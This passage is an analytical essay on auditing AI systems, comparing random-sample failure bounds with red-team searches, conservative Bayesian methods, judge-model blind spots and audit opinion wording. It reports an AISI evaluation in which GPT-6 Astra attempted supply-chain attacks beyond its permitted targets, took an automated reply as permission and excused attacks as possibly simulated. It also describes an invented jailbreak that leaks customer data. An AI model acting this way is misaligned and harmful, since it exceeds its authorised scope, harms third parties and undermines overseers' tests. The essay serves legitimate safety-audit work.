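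In the assistant's actual case, the sample was clean but the search found a failure. The same upper bound holds for ordinary use, but the company can no longer claim that the assistant never discloses data. Much of the tail risk now depends on who learns the prompt that caused the failure. Another 3,000 clean conversations would halve the bound on ordinary use but leave the attack term unchanged. The company would do better to find out which variants of the prompt work, how much data one success can expose, and whether it would notice someone using the prompt.

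Suppose instead that three of the 3,000 conversations contain disclosures and all four search campaigns find nothing. The estimate for ordinary use is then 1,000 disclosures a day, with an upper bound of about 2,600. The sample shows that the assistant can fail, so the auditor has to ask why the experts missed the failure. Perhaps they tried elaborate attacks and ignored dull requests about shared orders. Or the assistant may fail at random in one conversation in 1,000, whatever the customer types. Four campaigns of 200 prompts each would miss such a failure 45% of the time. The auditor should confirm the three disclosures, replay those conversations many times, and give them to the experts as starting points. The clean search is also weaker evidence about severe attacks, since the experts missed a failure that ordinary customers encountered.

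When both tests find failures, the auditor needs to know whether the failures have the same cause. If the three sampled conversations also contain a claim to be acting for another customer, one repair might reduce both terms. Otherwise, the company probably has at least two problems. Some of the sampled disclosures may have come from people who already knew the prompt. These belong in the attack term, and counting them in both terms would overstate the harm. The sampled failures give the auditor some evidence about severity in ordinary use, but the three cases are probably typical rather than the worst. After a repair, the auditor has to repeat both the sample and the search.

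### Why past traffic can't bound the attack term

Last month's conversations took place before anyone outside the audit knew the prompt, so the auditor could not have learned from them how many people will use it next month, even by reading all 30 million.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what a clean test still proves when use no longer matches the test. They divide uses into classes and look for the worst set of failure rates that is still compatible with the clean result. The worst case puts the failures in the class with the fewest tests relative to its future share of use. If one class dominates in this way, the 95% upper bound is about

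*share of future use* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*tests in that class*)).

Their worked example has 3,000 clean tests, only six of them in the rarest class. While that class makes up 0.2% of use, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If its share grows to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. For the support assistant, the bound would rise from 1,000 disclosures a day to 40,000.

If a class of conversations has not been tested, the upper bound counts every conversation in it as a failure, because no test result rules that out. If 10,000 of the next million conversations are attacks of a kind that never appeared in the records, the upper bound is 10,000 disclosures from those attacks plus about 1,000 from everything else.

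Bishop and Povyakalo recommend extra tests in rare classes that might grow. In their example, 300 more clean tests in the rarest class reduce the 4% bound to 0.22%. Extra tests like these would protect the auditor against a surge in questions about lost passwords. They would not protect against attackers, because the method assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same, and attackers look for the inputs within a class that fail.

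### Severity when the worst has never happened

In the cost table, 30 disclosures to attackers do more harm than 1,000 accidental ones, so an auditor concerned with tail risk needs to know how bad the failures can get.

A sample is a poor way to estimate the average harm from a rare failure. Suppose that nine in ten disclosures expose one customer's record, and that each tenfold increase in size is ten times rarer, up to one disclosure in a million that exposes a million records. The average disclosure then exposes 6.4 records. An auditor who has seen 30 disclosures has a 74% chance of having seen none that exposed 100 records or more. In that case, the auditor would estimate an average of around 1.8 records, less than a third of the true figure, because most of the harm comes from sizes the auditor has never observed.

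A clean sample is even less useful, because it contains no failures whose severity the auditor could measure. Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate by the worst imaginable severity doesn't help. If a breach of the whole database would cost $10 million, the clean sample can't rule out 1,000 breaches a day, which would cost $10 billion. This figure is implausible and shows only how little 3,000 conversations reveal about such a breach.

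Searchers can aim at the worst outcome, and one success proves that it is possible. But they choose which harms to pursue, so the average severity of their successes isn't the average severity of the harm real attackers would cause. They also often work on a copy of the system with invented customers, so someone has to estimate how much harm the same disclosure would have done to real ones.

The best evidence about severity may come from the system's design. If the database limits each conversation to ten records, no conversation can expose more than ten, however the assistant behaves. The auditor can test that limit without waiting for a breach. An attacker could still open many conversations, so the company also needs a limit per account.

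### Two clean results with one judge

An auditor might multiply the evidence from a clean sample and a clean search. Suppose the auditor fears that the assistant discloses data once in 1,000 conversations and also has a weakness that each search campaign has a 50% chance of finding. Such an assistant would pass a sample of 3,000 conversations about 5% of the time and four campaigns about 6% of the time. With a perfect judge, passing both would cut the odds that the assistant is this bad about 320-fold.

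Now suppose an AI judge decides what counts as a disclosure, and there is a 10% chance that it can't recognise this kind, such as an address without a name.

| Clean result | Fall in the odds that the assistant is this bad |
|---|---|
| Sample alone | 6.9-fold |
| Search alone | 6.4-fold |
| Both, with two judges whose blind spots are unrelated | 44-fold |
| Both, with the same judge | 9.7-fold |

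When the same judge scores both the sample and the search, two clean results together are little stronger as evidence than the sample alone. Even a million more clean tests couldn't cut the odds more than tenfold, because a judge that can't recognize the failure would pass them all. The auditor would learn more from having people reread some of the conversations that the judge passed. A shared definition of failure, or a shared test environment that differs from the real product, can cause the same problem.

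In safety engineering, a multi-legged argument supports one claim with separate bodies of evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare the idea to the saying that two heads are better than one. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second leg adds to confidence in the claim.

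One safety argument was meant to show that a piece of safety software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence was a test of 4,602 demands without a failure and a mathematical proof that the program matched its written specification. The test relied on a correct "oracle", the procedure for judging each response, and the proof relied on a correct specification. Under the cautious assumptions used, a wrong oracle would pass every test, and any program would pass a proof against a wrong specification.

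With one set of beliefs, each leg alone left a 12% chance that the claim was false, and the two together left 4.5%, more than the 1.4% given by multiplying 12% by 12%. In another example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was sure to be right whenever the specification was wrong, and 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle was sure to be wrong too.

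A favorable result could even reduce confidence. In one case, an expert was 99.6% confident in the claim but expected the software to fail about once in 2,500 demands, so a test of 17,921 demands should have produced about seven failures. When it produced none, the chance that the oracle was wrong rose from 0.6% to 47%, and confidence in the claim fell to 67%. In another case, a test with no failures gave 99.96% confidence on its own, and adding a successful proof lowered it to 96.7%.

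Littlewood and Wright searched for beliefs that would produce these reversals, and they doubt that real experts would hold some of them. The first reversal is still useful to AI auditors, because a judge model serves as the oracle in an audit. If an auditor expects several failures and the judge reports none, the auditor needs to check the judge before treating the result as evidence of safety.

Engineers face a similar difficulty with backup systems. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* considers two software channels, either of which can keep a plant safe. If the assessor can't be certain that the channels fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities may make the pair look much safer than it is.

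### Conservative Bayesian inference

An auditor needs a prior to combine test results with evidence about how a system was built, but experts find it hard to state a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that they can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, start from a single belief, that the failure rate is below *y* with a doubt of *x*. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the rate at exactly *y* if the expert is right and at 100% if the expert is wrong. The chance that the next demand fails is then

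*x* + *y* − *xy*.

An expert who is 99% confident that the software fails less than once in 2,000 demands can therefore claim only about one failure in 95 demands. One clean demand rules out a failure rate of 100%, and after 50 clean demands the cautious figure is one in 1,745. That figure can't fall below one in 2,000, however long the software runs without a failure, because the expert has stated no belief about lower rates.

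The same method would greatly change the support assistant's figures. Suppose the auditor is 99% confident, from the design of the access controls, that the assistant discloses data in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. The worst-case expectation is then about 10,100 disclosures a day before testing and about 101 after 3,000 clean conversations, compared with an upper bound of 1,000 from the sample alone. The improvement depends on the auditor's 99% confidence, which the auditor would have to justify to people who may not share it.

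If the expert also gives some chance that the software has no faults, the cautious figure can keep falling. With a 50% chance of no faults, it reaches about one in 5,300 after 1,000 demands without a failure. That belief may be reasonable for a short program with a proof of correctness, but it is hard to defend for a language model, which assigns some probability to almost every possible output.

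*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the chance that software handles a given number of future demands without failing. Salako and Muhammad stress that conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another. An auditor therefore can't reuse a cautious prior for ordinary use to get a cautious answer about attacks.

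The basic model also treats demands as independent trials with the same failure probability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) do the same for autonomous vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence*. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can matter a lot. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses this by letting the assessor state beliefs about both the failure rate and the correlation between tests, then finding the worst prior for both at once.

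### One number or two

To decide whether to release a system, or which problem to repair first, a company needs to compare the two kinds of harm. If 100 users know the prompt, blocking it would save about $150,000 a day, whereas halving ordinary disclosures would save at most $50,000. The two expected harms can be added even if the same fault causes both, provided the auditor counts each failure once. Shared assumptions do affect how much confidence the auditor should have in the total.

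At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a combined calculation let reviewers relax the requirement for one part of the plant because they had numbers for the others. According to Bishop and colleagues, the safety software originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Reviewers then looked at the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup.

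An AI auditor has no comparable number for attacks. In the example, the total is $250,000 a day if 100 people use the prompt and $15.1 million if 10,000 do, so the result depends mostly on a guess about how many people will use it. Littlewood and Wright warn that even their small model gave results that would have been hard to explain from the numbers alone, and that automated calculation can create unwarranted confidence. Kaur does not settle how to combine evidence from different kinds of sources, and isn't confident that a formal rule would work in real safety cases.

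It seems best to report the two terms separately and give totals only for stated scenarios, such as 100 or 10,000 users who know the prompt. If the prompt later appears on a public forum, readers can update the number of attacks and recalculate the harm without waiting for another audit.

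## What an audit opinion covers: ordinary use, attack, or both

Because an audit opinion answers a stated claim, the claim determines which evidence the auditor needs. The support assistant's company could ask for an opinion on any of these:

- The assistant never discloses another customer's data.
- It did so in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations last month.
- An expert with ten hours and an ordinary customer account can't make it do so.

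The random sample supports the second claim. The first and third are false, because one expert found a prompt that works. Whoever picks the claim can therefore largely decide whether the same evidence leads to a favourable opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and to widen the scope if they find something worrying. They warn that under a narrow scope, a company can formally meet its commitments while nobody examines its most serious risks.

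### Three scopes

| Scope | Evidence needed | What the opinion leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in ordinary use | A random sample from complete records of a defined period, and a check on how many failures the judge misses | Attacks, new kinds of use, and failures too rare for the sample to show |
| Robustness against a named attacker | Searches by people or programs with that attacker's skill, access and budget, and their detection power on planted failures | Stronger attackers, the number of attacks, and the failure rate in ordinary use |
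| Both, with two separate conclusions | Both sets of evidence, with each sampled failure assigned to ordinary use or to an attack | The total failure rate, because nobody knows how many attacks will come |

Readers may think that a low failure rate in ordinary use means the assistant is hard to attack successfully. "Fewer than one in 1,000" also sounds safer than "up to 1,000 disclosures a day", so the auditor should give both figures.

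An opinion on robustness might state that the assistant withstood 10 hours of expert attack. Readers may assume that it would also withstand 20 hours, or an amateur who copies a working prompt from a website. If the experts found a prompt that makes the assistant leak data 30% of the time, readers may mistake that rate for the chance that a given conversation leaks data.

The main danger of a combined opinion is that the company quotes only the favourable half. A single overall grade would be no better, since "moderately safe" describes neither an assistant that rarely fails by accident nor one that an expert can break in an afternoon. The auditor can require in the contract that the company publish both conclusions together. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes only a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair.

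### Reasonable and limited assurance

In financial auditing, an auditor giving reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the accounts give a fair picture". Limited assurance takes less work and is usually worded negatively, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong". To interpret the negative form, readers need to know how hard the auditor looked.

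Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI companies with four assurance levels. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of testing one system, mostly from outside | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
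| 2, moderate | Months of testing, with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves compromised monitoring tools |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

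These levels mainly reflect how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says, rather than statistical confidence. If two auditors each read 3,000 random conversations and find no disclosures, they get the same upper bound on the disclosure rate, even if only one has full access. Full access does make it easier to check that the records are complete.

The level of assurance is also separate from how demanding the claim is. An auditor can be highly confident that the assistant fails in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, which still allows 1,000 disclosures a day.

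### Can a clean search support positive wording?

If all four experts had failed to get any data out of the assistant, the company would want the auditor to write "in our opinion, the assistant is robust against expert attackers". The cautious alternative would be "we found no way to make it disclose data".

Reasonable arguments support the positive version. The auditor can describe the search procedure so that others can repeat it, and can plant failures to measure its detection power. If the auditor starts with even odds that a weakness exists, and each independent campaign has a 50% chance of finding it if it does, five clean campaigns reduce the chance that it exists to about 3%. Financial auditors also give reasonable assurance without calculating every risk. They use their judgement to decide which key items to test, and the sampling standard lets them use non-statistical samples.

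The case against an opinion that covers attack is that no one can compute sampling risk for a search, because an expert's prompts aren't a random sample of any population. Measuring detection power only partly solves this problem. The results of the ten control campaigns are consistent with a true power of 22%, and at that power the auditor would need 12 clean campaigns instead of five to get the chance of a weakness below 5%. A real weakness may also be harder to find than the planted one, and auditors of AI systems have little of the experience that supports a financial auditor's judgement.

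For any broad claim of robustness, the case against positive wording seems stronger, and negative wording is more honest. The auditor could still use positive wording for a narrow claim, such as that the assistant probably has no weakness of the kind planted in the control. Accountants also have a third kind of report, on "agreed-upon procedures", in which they describe what they did and found but give no opinion. Reporting how much search effort the system withstood is similar.

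The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a negative finding of this type in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues). It tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found "no confirmed instances". Two of the models often refused research tasks, and a refused task doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged it. AISI adds that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

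None of this caution applies to a search that succeeds, because a confirmed disclosure supports positive wording with high assurance.

### What the Astra test measured

In September 2026, the institute published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a test of OpenAI's model. The researchers gave the model hacking exercises with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts at each exercise had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers tested whether the model would leave the exercise and attempt a supply-chain attack by slipping malicious code into public software that the target used. Another AI model simulated all the computers and people involved, so no real attack could happen.

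Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed attack of this kind, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models. "Completed" may be slightly too strong, because Souly and colleagues define this stage as attempting to deliver the malicious code, and the simulated owner of the software sometimes blocked it.

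The 29.2% comes from an adversarial search. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to provoke the behaviour, and the researchers ran each one five times with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block hacking) switched off. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early tests, the behaviour appeared in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. A different set of scenarios would have given a different percentage. The 29.2% therefore doesn't measure how often Astra does this for ordinary users, in real hacking exercises, or with the classifiers on.

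The measured attack rate could be too low or too high even for a real exercise like the simulated ones. Some runs ended while Astra was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. But Astra also often questioned whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that they might be simulated. It might have attacked less if it had been sure that the targets were real, though the researchers suspect that this justification was sometimes an excuse rather than the cause of the attack. In one case, Astra miscounted a 64-character code as having 63 characters and claimed that it must therefore be fake.

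The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable than either percentage. Even if all five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, leaving only 100 independent results per model, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap applies only to scenarios like these. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket, a software security company, reports results from OpenAI's own tests in the opposite direction to the institute's in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

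| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's scenarios: tried to deliver malicious code outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks: serious flags | 73 (0.13%) | 34 (0.06%) |

All three results could be correct, because the tests used different tasks and counted different failures. The third is closest to a failure rate in ordinary use, though only for work inside OpenAI. No one could assess an opinion that "Astra is safer than Sol" without knowing which of these claims the auditor meant.

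### Naming the configuration

The institute switched off the classifiers to learn about the model itself. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but didn't measure how much. If the classifiers stopped 99% of these attacks, about 0.3% of runs would still include one, compared with about 15% if they stopped half. Testing without safeguards is useful for estimating what could happen if they fail, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, but it can't support an opinion on the product customers use.

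A small change to a model's instructions can matter as much as a classifier. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to Astra's instructions, attacks in the ten selected scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. An audit opinion that named only the model, and not its instructions, would be compatible with either result.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A human operator could have refused, so the auditor has to record who or what answers the model's questions, along with the model's instructions, filters and tools.

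The description should also cover the environment around the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a later test in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

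Brundage and colleagues describe two ways a correct opinion can mislead readers about a company. In "configuration drift", the company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit, and the old conclusion no longer applies. In "portfolio blindness", the auditor tests the best-behaved product and misses a riskier one. For example, the support assistant's company might run a second version for its own staff, with access to every customer's record. An opinion on the public version wouldn't cover the staff version, even if both used the same model.

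### What current regimes ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate their models with methods such as benchmarks and red-teaming, usually with independent evaluators involved, and to keep monitoring the models after release. They also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers. They therefore have to search for failures and make some judgement about probability, but they don't have to measure a failure rate on a random sample of use. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers both intentional misuse and unintended behaviour.

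In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, Senate Bill 315, takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the audits become compulsory in January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These yearly compliance audits mainly check whether the developer did what the law requires. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the duties, which include publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks that covers third-party evaluations, among other things. The summary mentions neither a failure rate nor a minimum search effort. If a developer's framework promised red-teaming, an auditor could presumably check that it took place. But a developer could follow its framework and still have a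 model that fails often, so a clean compliance audit is not an opinion on the model's behaviour.

At least one legal definition distinguishes a failure in use from one provoked by a search. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a "critical safety incident" can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This part of the definition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

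Brundage and colleagues come closest to asking for both kinds of evidence in their January 2026 proposal. They want tests to cover a representative range of real-world inputs, safeguards to face strong adversarial pressure, and auditors to verify that the system they tested matches the one in use. But the proposal doesn't require a random sample with known selection probabilities or an upper bound on the failure rate, so an auditor could follow it without being able to tell readers how often the system fails.

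### An opinion on the support assistant

An auditor could combine the invented results for the support assistant in a short opinion like this:

> We examined release 4.2 of the support assistant, with the instructions, filters and access controls that customers used from 1 to 30 September 2026. We counted a failure when the assistant disclosed another customer's data, as confirmed against the company's records. Part 1 covers ordinary use. In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, the assistant disclosed such data in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 30 million conversations it handled in September. We removed our own experts' conversations from the complete logs and drew 3,000 of the rest at random. Two people read each one and found no disclosures. This limit has 95% confidence, assumes that the readers missed nothing, and allows for up to about 1,000 disclosures a day. Part 2 covers attack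 through an ordinary customer account. We conclude with reasonable assurance that the assistant is not robust against a professional red-teamer with ten hours. One of four such experts, working separately, found a prompt that disclosed another customer's data in 30 of 100 fresh conversations. Nothing came to our attention to show that these attackers could obtain payment details, but we give only limited assurance on this point because our control tests suggest that four campaigns could miss such a weakness as often as 37% of the time. Part 1 does not cover later months, new features or a rise in attacks. Part 2 does not show how often attacks happen, or what attackers with more time or better access could do. We give no opinion on the total number of disclosures to expect, on other versions of the assistant, or on other kinds of harm. Part 2 lapses if the company changes the assistant or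 if someone publishes a better method of attack. The company may not publish either part without the other.
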